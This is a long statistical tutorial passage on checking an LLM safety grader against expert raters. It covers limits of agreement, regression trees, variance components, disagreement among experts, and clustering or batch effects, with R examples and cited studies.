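Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, acknowledge that unequal error can create a trend. They expect the trend to be noticeable only when one method has much more error than the other, because variation between subjects normally outweighs the effect of the error. A wider range of severity does weaken the trend. If true severity had a variance of 4 in the example with one expert, the slope would be −0.12 instead of −0.40.

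Replacing the mean with the expert's score makes things worse, because the slope for the perfect grader becomes −0.50. The grader's score isn't a safe alternative either, because responses that the grader consistently overrates will have both a high score and a high difference, which creates a false trend in the opposite direction. Bland and Altman show both effects in 200 pairs of blood pressure readings, one from the finger and one from the arm. The direction of the trend depended on the horizontal axis. The difference, finger minus arm, had a correlation of +0.17 with the mean, −0.14 with the arm reading and +0.44 with the finger reading.

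Repeated ratings let a team check how much of a trend is due to noise. Suppose that, across the company's 100 answers, the variance is 4.00 for the grader's item means and 4.48 for the experts'. The covariance with the overall mean is (4.00 − 4.48)/2 = −0.24, which suggests that the grader is slightly lenient on severe answers. But noise adds a variance of 0.10/5 = 0.02 to the grader's averages and 1.50/3 = 0.50 to the experts'. Subtracting the noise leaves 3.98 for both, so it explains the whole trend. The slope was only −0.06 to begin with, because the answers vary widely in severity and each score is an average.

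A team without repeated ratings can't make this check. Yoshioka, Honson and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT on optometry and vision science exam questions*, drew Bland-Altman plots for eight answers that a person and several versions of ChatGPT had marked. They report that ChatGPT's marks were close to the human's for good answers but further above them for weak ones. The human marks ran from 45 to 85, while GPT-3.5's ran from 70 to 90 and GPT-4's from 60 to 90. That difference in spread automatically produces the reported pattern. We can't tell from eight answers, each marked once by one person, whether the models were too generous to weak answers or the human marker was inconsistent.

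The best remedy is to measure severity with ratings that aren't used to calculate the difference. For each answer, the company could pick one of the three experts at random, use that person's score as the severity covariate, and compare the grader with the other two. In the perfect-grader example, this removes the false trend because the error in one expert's score is unrelated to the errors in the other two. The drawbacks are that the covariate is noisier and each difference uses fewer experts. A trend can remain if the experts as a group consistently rate some answers higher than the grader does, but it then comes from that consistent disagreement rather than random scatter. The package's built-in option uses the same ratings for both purposes, so a team would have to calculate this covariate itself.

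### Disagreement between experts as a covariate

With COAT, the variance of the experts' scores for an item is a problematic covariate for testing whether the grader does worse on answers that the experts find contentious. The number that the tree uses for an item's spread already includes that variance, so the tree would partly be testing whether the variance is related to itself.

Suppose that the company's answers are all equally contentious and the scatter in each expert's scores is normally distributed with a variance of 1.50. With only three experts per answer, some trios will agree closely by chance. The correlation between the experts' variance and the spread number would be about 0.5, and the test statistic about 25. If the tree split the answers in half, the apparent limits of agreement would be the bias ± 2.5 for the "agreed" answers and ± 3.4 for the "contested" ones, although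 the correct limits for both halves are the bias ± 3.0.

Selecting items by disagreement also explains why a grader appeared to do better than people on contested code summaries in a study by He and colleagues. The study covered 1,163 code summaries with three human ratings each, 400 commit messages with six, and 124 pieces of code with nine. They compared the grader with the median of all the human scores, but compared each person with the median of the others' scores.

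On the most contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median, measured by alpha, was 0.43 higher than the held-out humans' agreement. The researchers then put a person in the grader's role and selected the contested summaries by the disagreement between the other two raters. The person's lead over those two was similar, at 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead over the same two raters on the same summaries was only 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python.

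This happens because a summary counts as contested when its raters' scores are far apart, and chance errors in opposite directions can push them apart. Those raters therefore necessarily agree poorly with each other on contested summaries. A person or model that played no part in the selection makes errors no larger than usual, so its scores will tend to be closer to the middle of the raters' scores than the raters' scores are to each other.

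On the commit messages, most of GPT-4's apparent lead over the human raters disappeared when the researchers changed how they measured it. On messages where the raters disagreed most about how well the text explained a change, GPT-4's alpha with the median was 0.63, while the humans' alpha with each other was 0.40. Using the held-out human baseline of 0.57 instead cut the lead from 0.24 (before rounding) to 0.06. The researchers then split the six raters into two groups of three, using one group to select the contested messages and the other to measure agreement. Across all 20 ways of choosing the selecting group, the average lead was 0.03.

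Splitting the raters also fixes the problem for a tree. With six experts per answer, the company could use three to measure how contentious the answer is and compare the grader with the other three. If some answers are harder to judge, the experts within each group will tend to disagree about them, and the tree can still find the difference. With only three experts, the company would need two to measure disagreement, which would leave one for the comparison.

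He and colleagues recommend that people continue to review contested items. A team can't tell whether a new item is contested until several people have rated it. The grader's variation between runs is easier to measure and might be a useful stand-in, but the company would have to test whether it predicts disagreement with experts. It would also need to keep the runs separate, for example by using two of the five to measure the variation and the other three to calculate the differences.

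## When repeated ratings are not repeats of one measurement

Bland and Altman wrote their formula for unpaired replicates with medical instruments in mind. It assumes that a method's ratings of one item vary independently around a single value, with the same spread for every item. Two blows into the same breathing meter come close to meeting those assumptions. Ratings by three experts don't, because the experts are different people. Five runs of a grader don't either, because a mistake caused by the model or the prompt will appear in all five.

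In the company's data, disagreement between experts makes up two thirds of the variance, so it is worth knowing what that disagreement consists of.

### What the experts' variance contains

Suppose three experts score an answer 4, 6 and 5. The expert who gave the 6 may score everything about a point higher than her colleagues. She may have a considered view that this answer is dangerous, and would give it a 6 again next month. Or she may have misread it. A model with a term for each possibility is

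yᵢⱼₖ = μ + Aᵢ + Bⱼ + Vᵢⱼ + Eᵢⱼₖ

- μ is the overall mean, and Aᵢ is how far experts in general place answer i above or below it.
- Bⱼ is expert j's severity.
- Vᵢⱼ is expert j's own view of answer i, beyond their general severity.
- Eᵢⱼₖ is the slip that expert j makes on occasion k.

If each expert rates an answer once, the within-item variance estimates σ_B² + σ_V² + σ_E². Only σ_E² is noise in the formula's sense.

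Mixing the three kinds of variation does little harm to the company's limits. The company assigned its experts at random, and the limits are meant to apply to any one expert from the population, who would bring all three kinds of variation. If the same three experts had rated all 100 answers, the formula would have left out a third of the severity variance, because the panel's average severity would have shifted every answer's average rating equally and been counted as bias.

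The mixture does matter when the company decides what to do about the disagreement. Ordinary ratings can separate severity from the rest, because a strict expert is strict on many answers. To separate views from slips, the company could ask some experts to score the same answers again a few weeks later, without seeing their first scores. Severity and considered views should stay the same, so the variance of the difference between an expert's two scores is 2σ_E². If that came to 0.60, slips would account for 0.30 of the 1.50. (Experts who remember their first score will make this figure too small.) The full breakdown might look like this, with invented numbers:

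| Source | Variance | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.40 | Joint training, or subtracting each expert's estimated severity |
| Considered views | 0.80 | Clearer criteria, or a decision about whose view counts |
| Slips | 0.30 | More time per answer, or a second reading |

### Views that more ratings do not average away

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset with enough ratings per item to show lasting differences of view, although its raters are members of the public, not experts. 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For each conversation, they answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of unsafe. The researchers removed 19 people whose work looked careless, for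 example because they answered very fast or gave every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 rated conversations safe about 60% of the time and unsafe 33%, and were otherwise unsure.

A trust-and-safety specialist also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five specialists checked the label. The specialists' label differed from the public's majority vote on 34% of conversations. The specialists said unsafe and the public said safe on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%. With 104 votes, individual mistakes mostly cancel out unless the vote is close, so collecting more ratings from the same public would not remove this difference. A grader that matched the specialists perfectly would look far too harsh to a team that checked it against the public. The 34% rate won't apply to ordinary traffic, though, because the researchers chose adversarial conversations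 and balanced the safe and unsafe labels.

The public raters also disagreed with each other systematically. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) divides the agreement within each demographic group by that group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders.

| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
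|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

The researchers tested whether such ratios could arise by chance by shuffling the demographic profiles among the raters while keeping each rater's answers together. An ordinary test would have wrongly treated ratings from the same rater or of the same conversation as independent. All four ratios in the table were significant at the 5% level, but only the one for White men remained significant after correction for the number of tests. White men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", so their agreement with each other is partly shared leniency.

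Neither age nor gender mattered on its own. These groups were small, with nine White men and nine Asian women. Agreement was low within every group, so most of the disagreement was between people of similar background. Asian women agreed more with people outside their group than with each other, so they did not share a view as a group.

Experts may divide along other lines, such as profession, employer or country, and their training may make them more alike than members of the public are. The DICES ratings can't show the size of either effect. Aroyo and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot yet tell sincere disagreement from careless rating or poorly designed questions. A team can at least record its experts' backgrounds and check whether their scores differ by background.

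### When more than one score is reasonable

An expert may also think that several scores are defensible and have to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such rating tasks indeterminate and describe how the final labels come about:

Oᵢ = Fᵢ (Eᵢ θᵢ)

Here θᵢ holds the share of raters who, after careful thought, would accept each possible set of labels for item i. The matrix Eᵢ describes how slips change those sets, and Fᵢ describes how people choose one label from the set they have in mind. Oᵢ holds the share of each label in the ratings they give.

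The single labels don't show what the raters thought. They split evenly if half the experts are sure an answer is harmful and the other half are sure it is safe, but also if every expert thinks both labels are reasonable and picks one at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters never make mistakes, the labels determine θᵢ only if each set of acceptable labels has its own option, such as "could be either".

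This can create a bias between a grader and experts even when they see an answer in the same way. Suppose both consider any score from 4 to 6 reasonable, but the experts tend to choose 4 and the grader 6. The difference is +2, the largest the company accepts. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that when people and graders leaned in opposite directions like this, agreement on single labels did not reliably identify the best grader.

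They also compared five graders on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The grader ranked first by the usual agreement measure matched the human raters' decisions to allow or block a comment 55% of the time, while another grader matched them 84% of the time. But that result assumes that 30% of the raters who chose the "not toxic or hard to say" option would also have accepted "toxic", and nobody had asked them. If the figure was 20% or less, the grader ranked first by the usual measure was the best one.

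It would be better for the company to ask its experts for the lowest and highest scores they would defend, as well as the one they prefer. If the grader's scores nearly always fall inside those ranges, much of the spread comes from how people and the grader choose among reasonable scores. If they often fall outside, the grader and the experts really do disagree about the answers.

### What repeated grader runs leave out

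Repeated runs scatter around the grader's own average for an answer, which may be far from the experts' average. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows how much repeated runs can miss. The tutorial applies generalizability theory, which divides the variance of a score among the conditions that produced it, such as the prompt, the model and the run. In its simulated data, three models score 120 requests written by learners of English, using four wordings of the same prompt and five runs of each combination.

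| Source | Variance | Do repeated runs of one grader show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences between the requests | 1.089 | – |
| Some models or prompts score everything higher | 0.139 | No |
| Models or prompts disagree about particular requests | 0.278 | No |
| Variation from run to run | 0.108 | Yes |

The last three rows are error, but only about a fifth of it appears in repeated runs of a single grader. A reliability check based on those runs counts a model's peculiar judgements as real differences between requests, which gives (1.089 + 0.278)/(1.089 + 0.278 + 0.108) = 0.93. If the peculiar judgements count as error, the reliability is 1.089/1.475 = 0.74. Averaging five runs raises it only to 0.78, while averaging one run each from two models with two prompts raises it to 0.88.

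Kishore chose the variances, so these figures don't describe any real grader. In real safety data, the choice of model can matter even more. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three models judged 141 responses to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreement about particular responses made up another 16.7%. Run-to-run noise made up less than 0.5%, partly because averaging had already removed most of it. Its share of the variance in single ratings was much larger.

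None of this invalidates the company's limits of agreement. The company uses one model with one prompt, so its comparison with experts captures both the model's overall strictness, as part of the bias, and its peculiar judgements, as part of the item-by-method variance. But the limits apply only to that model and prompt. They may no longer hold if the company rewords the prompt or the provider updates the model without notice, even if the runs were consistent.

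Using several models doesn't remove errors that they share. Kishore built one such error into the simulation by making all three models rate longer requests higher. The average over all models and prompts still passed the standard checks, with a correlation of 0.88 with the human mean and a mean difference close to zero. But the difference rose by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. A tree with length among its covariates would very probably have detected this, because length explained 20% of the variance in the differences, which with 120 items gives a test statistic of about 24.

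When a grader's runs are nearly identical, as they can be at a low temperature, its within-item variance is close to zero. The formula still gives the right total, because all of the grader's error is then in the bias and the item-by-method variance. The extra runs cost money but add almost no information.

### Consistent graders that disagree with experts

A Japanese study of counselling, *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), separates graders' consistency from their agreement with experts. Four graders each scored 18 simulated sessions, in which one AI system counselled another, three times. Fifteen experts, most with at least ten years of counselling experience, rated the sessions from 1 to 5, and each session received eight to ten expert ratings. Higher scores mean better counselling, so a positive difference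 (grader minus expert) means the grader was more generous than the experts.

These results are for overall quality. Reliability here is the intraclass correlation of a single run, so a value of 1 would mean that runs never differed.

| Grader | Run-to-run reliability | Grader minus experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | +1.17 |
| Fable 5 | 0.81 | +1.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.72 | +1.53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.51 | +1.93 |

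The more consistent graders were closer to the experts here, but even the best scored more than a point above them on a scale that spans four points. On partnership (how well the counsellor worked with the client as an equal), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were almost equally consistent, at 0.92 and 0.90, but GPT-5.5 scored about 0.7 points above the experts while Claude Opus 4.8 almost exactly matched them. Repeated runs alone would not have shown this difference.

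Gemini 3.5 Flash also gave all six sessions from one of the AI counsellors the maximum score of 5 for overall quality on all three runs. Its within-item variance for those sessions was therefore zero, but its scores were 1.75 points higher than the experts' average of 3.25.

The experts were much less consistent than the graders. The intraclass correlation for a single expert ranged from 0.03 to 0.26, depending on the dimension. The lowest figure was for how well the counsellor dealt with a client's reluctance to change, which the simulated clients rarely showed. The experts also came from several professions and had no joint training for the study, so a trained panel might agree better. Differences between experts in severity and opinion count as error in the experts' figure. The graders' figure can't include such differences because each grader is compared only with itself, so the higher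 figure doesn't show that the graders were better judges.

### A tree that splits because the experts differ

If ratings scatter more on some kinds of item than on others, the overall limits of agreement are still a fair average, but a regression tree may split on the difference in scatter. Messing found that the variance between runs ranged from 0.001 for specialised advice to 0.033 for sex crimes. How much experts disagree may well vary by topic too.

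Suppose the company's answers fall under two topics, with no bias in either (the numbers are invented). The grader behaves the same way in both, but the experts agree well about topic 1 and poorly about topic 2.

| | Topic 1 | Topic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Item-by-method variance | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Grader noise | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Expert variance | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Total variance | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Limits, grader against one expert | ±1.96 | ±3.39 |
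| Limits, one expert against another | ±1.96 | ±4.38 |

The tree would almost certainly split on topic. With 50 answers on each topic, five runs and three experts per answer, the test statistic would typically be about 23, and with three covariates it only has to exceed 8.2 for the tree to split. The split is correct because agreement does differ between the topics, but it is easy to misread. If the acceptable difference is 2 points, the grader passes on topic 1 and fails on topic 2, so the company might have a human reviewer rate topic 2 instead. That would make matters worse, because two experts on that topic can differ by more than four points.

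The last row of the table shows that the cause is disagreement between experts. The limits between two experts, which don't involve the grader, more than double from topic 1 to topic 2. Even a perfect grader would have limits of ±3.10 against a single expert on topic 2. The company should check its criteria for that topic and whether the experts are answering the same question.

The opposite mistake, missing a real difference, is harder to notice. Suppose that on topic 1 the experts' variance is still 0.50 but the item-by-method variance is 2.40. The total is then 3.00 on both topics, so there is no difference in spread for the tree to find. Yet the true gaps between grader and experts would range over about ±3.0 points on topic 1 and only ±1.2 on topic 2. The experts' disagreement on topic 2 would hide the grader's larger errors on topic 1.

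One way round both problems is to grow a second tree on a number that leaves out the noise. COAT's second number for each answer adds noise back to the squared distance. The company could subtract it instead:

(ȳᵢ − d̄)² − s²_Gᵢ/5 − s²_Eᵢ/3

On average, this equals the item-by-method variance, apart from a small correction for estimating d̄. If the company uses it with the mean difference in the `ctree` command, the tree should not split the topics when only the experts differ. In the case where the totals COAT compares are equal, the test statistic would typically be about 10, so 100 answers would often, but not always, be enough to detect the grader's errors. This variant follows from the variance formula and is not part of the published COAT method, so the company should treat its splits as leads to investigate.

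### Models that separate the sources

The simplest remedy is to report the variance components for each subgroup along with its limits of agreement. On topic 2, the variance of the item mean differences would be about 1.25. Subtracting the noise left in the averages gives 1.25 − 0.10/5 − 2.50/3 = 0.40, the same as on topic 1. With 50 answers per topic, the standard error of this estimate would be about 0.12 on topic 1 and 0.28 on topic 2, where greater disagreement among experts makes the estimate less precise.

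To separate severity as well, the company can use a mixed-effects model, which treats the answers and the experts as random samples from larger populations. For each expert rating, it calculates the grader's mean score for the answer minus the expert's score, and fits

dᵢⱼ = δ + rᵢ + sⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where δ is the bias, rᵢ is how far the gap on answer i departs from it, sⱼ is the effect of expert j's severity, and eᵢⱼ is everything else. A strict expert has a negative sⱼ, because the expert's score is subtracted. In R, with one row for each of the 300 expert ratings, the commands are:

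```r
library(lme4)
fit <- lmer(difference ~ 1 + (1 | answer) + (1 | expert), data = ratings)
```

Suppose the variances are 0.70 for answers, 0.40 for experts and 1.10 for the remainder. Averaging the grader's ratings removed four fifths of its noise variance, so the company adds back 0.08. The total is 0.70 + 0.40 + 1.10 + 0.08 = 2.28, as before, and the limits are still −3.36 to +2.56. But the company can now also calculate limits for a named expert by counting that expert's severity as bias instead of variance. For an expert half a point stricter than average, the bias is −0.90, the variance is 1.88, and the limits are −3.59 to +1.79.

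*Application of Mixed Effects Limits of Agreement* (Parker, Weir and colleagues, 2016) used a related model to compare the breathing monitors in the lung-disease study. The 21 patients had different numbers of readings, and some could not manage every activity, so the data were badly unbalanced. The model included a random effect for each patient and a fixed effect for each activity. For the monitor that agreed best, it gave limits of −8.63 to +4.27 breaths per minute, compared with −8.74 to +4.38 from an extended version of Bland and Altman's calculation. The two sets of limits are close, so the model's main benefit is that it handles unbalanced data and several sources of variance.

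In that analysis, Parker and colleagues left the variation between activities out of the total, so their limits describe agreement after adjusting for activity. Adding topic to the company's model would likewise leave out the variation between topics, making the limits too narrow for a mixture of topics with different biases. Parker and colleagues also assumed a constant residual variance. With that assumption, a single model for topics 1 and 2 would average the experts' variances to about 1.50 and hide the difference, so the company should fit a separate model to each subgroup or allow the residual variance to differ.

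If every expert has rated every item, limits of agreement with the mean show how closely the experts agree among themselves. Christensen and colleagues base them on a two-way random-effects model:

yᵢⱼ = μ + Aᵢ + Bⱼ + Eᵢⱼ

This is the earlier model for experts with views and slips combined in the last term. An older version of these limits, by Jones and colleagues, left out differences in severity and so made experts who differ in strictness appear to agree too well. The corrected estimate is easy to calculate from each rating's distance from its item's mean:

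±1.96 √[ΣΣ(yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)² / N]

where N is the total number of ratings. With three experts who rate everything, it would give about ±1.13 on topic 1 and ±2.53 on topic 2. The model also yields each source separately. The variance in severity is (MSB − MSE)/a, where a is the number of items, MSB is the mean square between experts and MSE is the residual mean square from an analysis of variance.

Christensen and colleagues extend the model to experts who rate each item several times, but they assume that an expert's repeated ratings of an item are independent once severity is accounted for. An expert with a settled view of an answer will tend to give it the same score again. A team that collects second ratings should add the Vᵢⱼ term, because without it one person's repeated opinion counts as independent evidence. The calculation should also exclude the grader, because the model assumes that all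 raters come from the same population and have the same residual variance.

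## When the rated items are not independent

COAT turns all the ratings of an item into one pair of numbers, so five grader runs on the same answer count as one observation. But it treats the items as independent. In simulations by Karapetyan and colleagues, the test's error rate stayed close to the intended rate, but every simulated subject was independent of the others. Real items often share something, such as the experts who rated them or the prompt that produced them.

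Bland and Altman admit that their early papers never mentioned the assumption of independence, because it applies to every type of statistical analysis. In an extreme example they give, a study compared two ways of measuring each kidney's share of a patient's kidney function, and counted the left and right kidneys of 20 patients as separate observations. The two shares add up to 100%, so if one method puts the left kidney 3 points higher than the other method does, it must put the right kidney 3 points lower. The mean difference between the methods is therefore exactly zero, however badly they agree.

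Safety ratings are rarely this strongly dependent, and weaker dependence usually leaves the overall limits of agreement almost unchanged. It is more likely to distort the tree's p-values, especially when whatever the items share is associated with a covariate.

### Experts who rate only one topic

In an invented example, three doctors each rate the same 50 medical answers, and three other experts each rate the same 50 general answers. The grader is equally good on both topics. Rater severity has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the item mean differences within a topic have a variance of 1.

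The test assumes that the gap in bias between the topics has a standard error of

√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.20

This leaves out severity. The average severity of three experts has a variance of 0.64/3 = 0.213, and it shifts all 50 answers on a topic together. The true standard error is

√(0.04 + 0.213 + 0.213) = 0.68

If the doctors happen to be stricter than the other experts, the grader will look lenient on medical answers. A test of bias alone at the 5% level finds a difference whenever the gap exceeds 1.96 × 0.20 = 0.39 points. With a true standard error of 0.68, chance produces a gap that large about 57% of the time. COAT's joint test of bias and spread would give a false alarm about half the time, or just over 40% of the time after correction for three covariates.

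Shuffling doesn't protect against this. In the real data, the doctors' severity all falls on one topic, but shuffling spreads their answers across both topics, so the severity largely cancels out.

Adding items makes false alarms more frequent, because it shrinks the standard error used in the test but not the error that comes from having only six experts.

| Design | Assumed standard error | True standard error | False alarms (bias alone) |
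|---|---|---|---|
| Separate panels of three, 50 answers per topic | 0.20 | 0.68 | 57% |
| Separate panels of three, 500 answers per topic | 0.06 | 0.66 | 85% |
| The same three experts rate everything, severity constant | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5% |
| The same three experts rate everything, severity varies by topic | 0.20 | 0.38 | 31% |

When the same experts rate both topics, an expert who is a point too strict on everything lowers both biases equally, so the gap between them doesn't change. But experts may be stricter on some topics than on others. A doctor who has seen the consequences of medical mistakes may be harsh about medical advice and relaxed about everything else. In the last row, each expert's severity on a topic varies around their usual severity with a standard deviation of 0.4. This adds 2 × 0.16/3 = 0.107 to the variance of the gap and raises the false-alarm rate to 31%.

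The company used random assignment, which also deals with constant severity. Strict trios are as likely to get a medical answer as a general one, so shuffling the topics is valid. Severity that varies by topic is still a problem, but its effect shrinks as the pool grows.

A team that has already used separate panels has few options. It could run a correct test by treating the six experts as the sample, but that leaves only 4 degrees of freedom, so the gap would have to reach about 1.9 points to be significant. Having all six experts rate 20 extra answers would be more useful, because the team could then estimate how much stricter one panel is and subtract that from the gap. If the residual variance of each expert's ratings is 1.10, as in the company's mixed-effects model, this correction would cut the standard error from 0.68 to about 0.28. It works only if the doctors are as strict on the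 extra answers as on the medical ones.

None of this is an error if the team wants the grader to match those particular doctors, because their severity is part of the target. The split is wrong only if the team takes it to describe doctors in general.

### Many responses to one prompt

To get more items with little extra work, a team may generate several responses to each prompt or fill in one template with different details. A grader that misunderstands a prompt will probably misjudge most of the responses to it.

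Suppose there are 20 prompts with ten responses each, and the differences for two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values of language models, borrows a correction for this from survey sampling. The design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

where m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation. For a covariate that has one value per prompt, such as topic, the 200 responses carry about as much information as 200/3.7 = 54 independent ones. A 5% test of bias alone would give a false alarm about 31% of the time.

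Generating more responses to the same 20 prompts adds little information. With 100 per prompt, the 2,000 responses would be as informative as about 65 independent ones, and this figure cannot exceed 20/0.3 ≈ 67. Seventy different prompts with one response each would be more informative than any number of responses to these 20.

The team can estimate ρ from an analysis of variance of the mean differences, with prompts as the groups. If B is the mean square between prompts and W the mean square within them, then

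ρ = (B − W) / [B + (m − 1)W]

For example, B = 3.7 and W = 0.7 give ρ = 3.0/10.0 = 0.3. Real differences between topics also make responses to the same prompt look alike, so ρ is better calculated within each topic.

The effect is different for a covariate that varies within prompts. If every prompt has five short responses and five long ones, differences between prompts cancel out when the test compares the two lengths. The test then gives false alarms only about 2% of the time, which also means it misses some real differences it could have found.

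The overall bias also becomes less precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a clustered standard error for an average score, which also works for an average difference:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of responses and s_ic is the score of response i in cluster c. The added term is large when responses in the same cluster tend to be on the same side of the average. With a variance of 1 in the example above, the standard error rises from 0.07 to 0.14.

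### Many responses from one model

Responses from one chatbot share a style and often omit the same things. The correlation may be weaker than for a shared prompt, but the clusters are usually larger. If eight chatbots supply 25 responses each and the correlation is only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, nearly as large as in the prompt example.

Whether this matters depends on the conclusion the team wants to draw. If the tree splits one named chatbot from the others, the result is about those chatbots, and having many responses from each helps. If the tree splits on a property of the chatbots, such as whether they share the grader's provider, the team has only eight cases to generalise from. *GYROval* cites Abadie and colleagues for the general point that whether to treat data as clustered depends on how the researchers sampled the data and assigned treatments, not only on whether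 the observations are correlated.

Standard corrections are also less reliable with so few clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. It puts the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% when researchers compare 11 to 20 models.

The company's answers all come from one chatbot, so this kind of clustering can't create a false split. But the limits of agreement may not hold for another chatbot or a new version of the same one.

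### Items graded in one batch

Some teams send the grader many items in a single request to avoid repeating the criteria. The score of one item can then depend on the other items in the request.

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, measured how much an AI judge's previous decision affects its next one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches, with all 30 in a new random order in each batch. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals immediately after a rejection but 66.6% immediately after an acceptance. Because the order was random, the proposals themselves can't explain this gap of 6.4 points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9).

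The paper models the log-odds that the grader accepts proposal v at position j of batch t as

θᵥ + βYₜ,ⱼ₋₁ + γFₜⱼ + uₜ

- θᵥ is the quality of the proposal, as the grader judges it.
- Yₜ,ⱼ₋₁ is 1 if the grader accepted the previous proposal and 0 if not, so β is the effect of the previous verdict.
- Fₜⱼ is 1 for the first proposal in the batch and 0 for the rest, so γ is the effect of coming first.
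- uₜ is how lenient the grader is in that batch as a whole.

One previous verdict was enough to model Gemini's verdicts, but modeling the other two graders took three. In the model fitted to Claude Haiku 4.5, accepting one proposal cut the odds of accepting the next by about 65%. The odds of acceptance were about 6.5 times as high for the first proposal in a batch as for one that followed three rejections.

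Graders were also more lenient overall in some batches than in others. The variance of the batch effect uₜ was 0.45 for Gemini, 0.42 for Claude and 1.17 for GPT-5.4-mini. If GPT-5.4-mini would accept a proposal 50% of the time in an average batch, it would accept it 75% of the time in a batch one standard deviation more lenient.

Li and Ding tested the model on another 100 batches, and 34 of 36 observed probabilities of moving from one verdict to another fell within its 95% prediction intervals. They warn that the details apply only to these graders and this task. The three graders are also weaker than the best current models, so a team should test its own grader by scoring some items both alone and in batches.

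A tree can split on a covariate because of batch effects if the batches differ on that covariate. Suppose a team sends its 50 Portuguese answers in one batch and its 50 English answers in another, and repeats this five times with the same answers. If leniency varies between batches with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the batches add 2 × 0.25/5 = 0.10 to the variance of the gap in bias. The item mean differences again have a variance of 1, so the true standard error is 0.37 instead of 0.20, and a test of bias alone would give a false alarm about 29% of the time. Mixing the languages in every batch removes the problem.

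Li and Ding found another problem with comparing groups of items, which arises when quality varies more in one group than in the other. They simulated two groups of 15 items with the same average quality but much more variation in one group. A simple comparison of acceptance rates found a difference between the groups in 18.1% of data sets with 30 batches and 54.9% of those with 150, while a standard test based on the mixed model found one in only 3.8% to 5.5% of data sets.

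These false alarms arose because the probability of acceptance doesn't rise in a straight line with quality, so two groups with the same average quality but different spreads can have different acceptance rates. Ignoring the batches was not the cause, because the simple comparison already used whole batches as its units. A team that cares only about acceptance rates would be right to report the difference in those rates. But if the team is comparing average quality, collecting more batches makes it more likely to conclude wrongly that the groups differ.

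The simplest way to avoid batch effects is to send one item per request. If that costs too much, the team should reshuffle the items into new batches for every run. Each item then has different neighbours in each run, and most of the batch effect becomes part of the grader's noise between runs. Experts' ratings can also drift as they get tired or receive feedback, so they should see items in random order too.

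### What happens to other trees

No published simulation shows how COAT behaves when items are dependent, but Fokkema and Zeileis (2023), in *Subgroup detection in linear growth curve models*, tested a related method, mixed-model trees, which are used to find groups of people who change differently over time. They generated 3,200 data sets, each with five measurements on each of 100 or 250 subjects. The correct tree always had three splits.

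The default method made more than three splits in 89% of the data sets on average. The first split was almost always on the right variable, so the excess splits were lower down the tree. Including a random effect for each subject did not solve the problem, because the default test still treated five measurements on one person as independent.

Using clustered covariances largely corrected the excess splits. This approach adds up the fitted model's scores for each subject before estimating how much the totals vary. With it, the average number of splits was close to three. On real data about children's progress at school, the correction also produced smaller trees, which predicted reading and maths better than the default ones.

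The 89% figure doesn't apply to COAT for several reasons. COAT already combines repeated ratings of an item, the type of dependence that caused the trouble here. The comparison applies when items replace the five measurements and prompts replace the subjects. Mixed-model trees also look for differences in a starting level and a slope, and can't find groups that differ only in the variance of their random effects. They use the model-based test, whereas COAT uses the shuffling test by default. Either kind of tree will still split too often if its test overcounts the evidence.

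### What a team can do in the analysis

Random assignment, shared experts and one response per prompt prevent most of these problems. If the data already exist, there are four main options.

**One summary per prompt.** The team averages the two COAT numbers over all the responses to a prompt and grows the tree on the averages. It should average the spread numbers of the individual responses, not calculate a new spread from the prompt's average difference, which would be too small. With the columns from the earlier `ctree` example and an added `prompt` column, the commands are:

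```r
prompts <- aggregate(cbind(gap, spread) ~ prompt + language + topic,
                     data = items, FUN = mean)
tree <- ctree(gap + spread ~ language + topic, data = prompts,
              control = ctree_control(minbucket = 10, minsplit = 25))
```

This is the safest choice when there are many prompts. With only 20, the tree would not test for a split, because `minsplit` requires 25 rows. Covariates that vary between responses to the same prompt, such as length, have to be left out or averaged.

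**Shuffling or resampling whole clusters.** To test whether disagreement depends on topic, the team can shuffle the topic labels among prompts, keeping all ten responses to a prompt together. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a statistic at least as large as the one from the original labels. Shuffling is straightforward if every prompt has the same number of responses.

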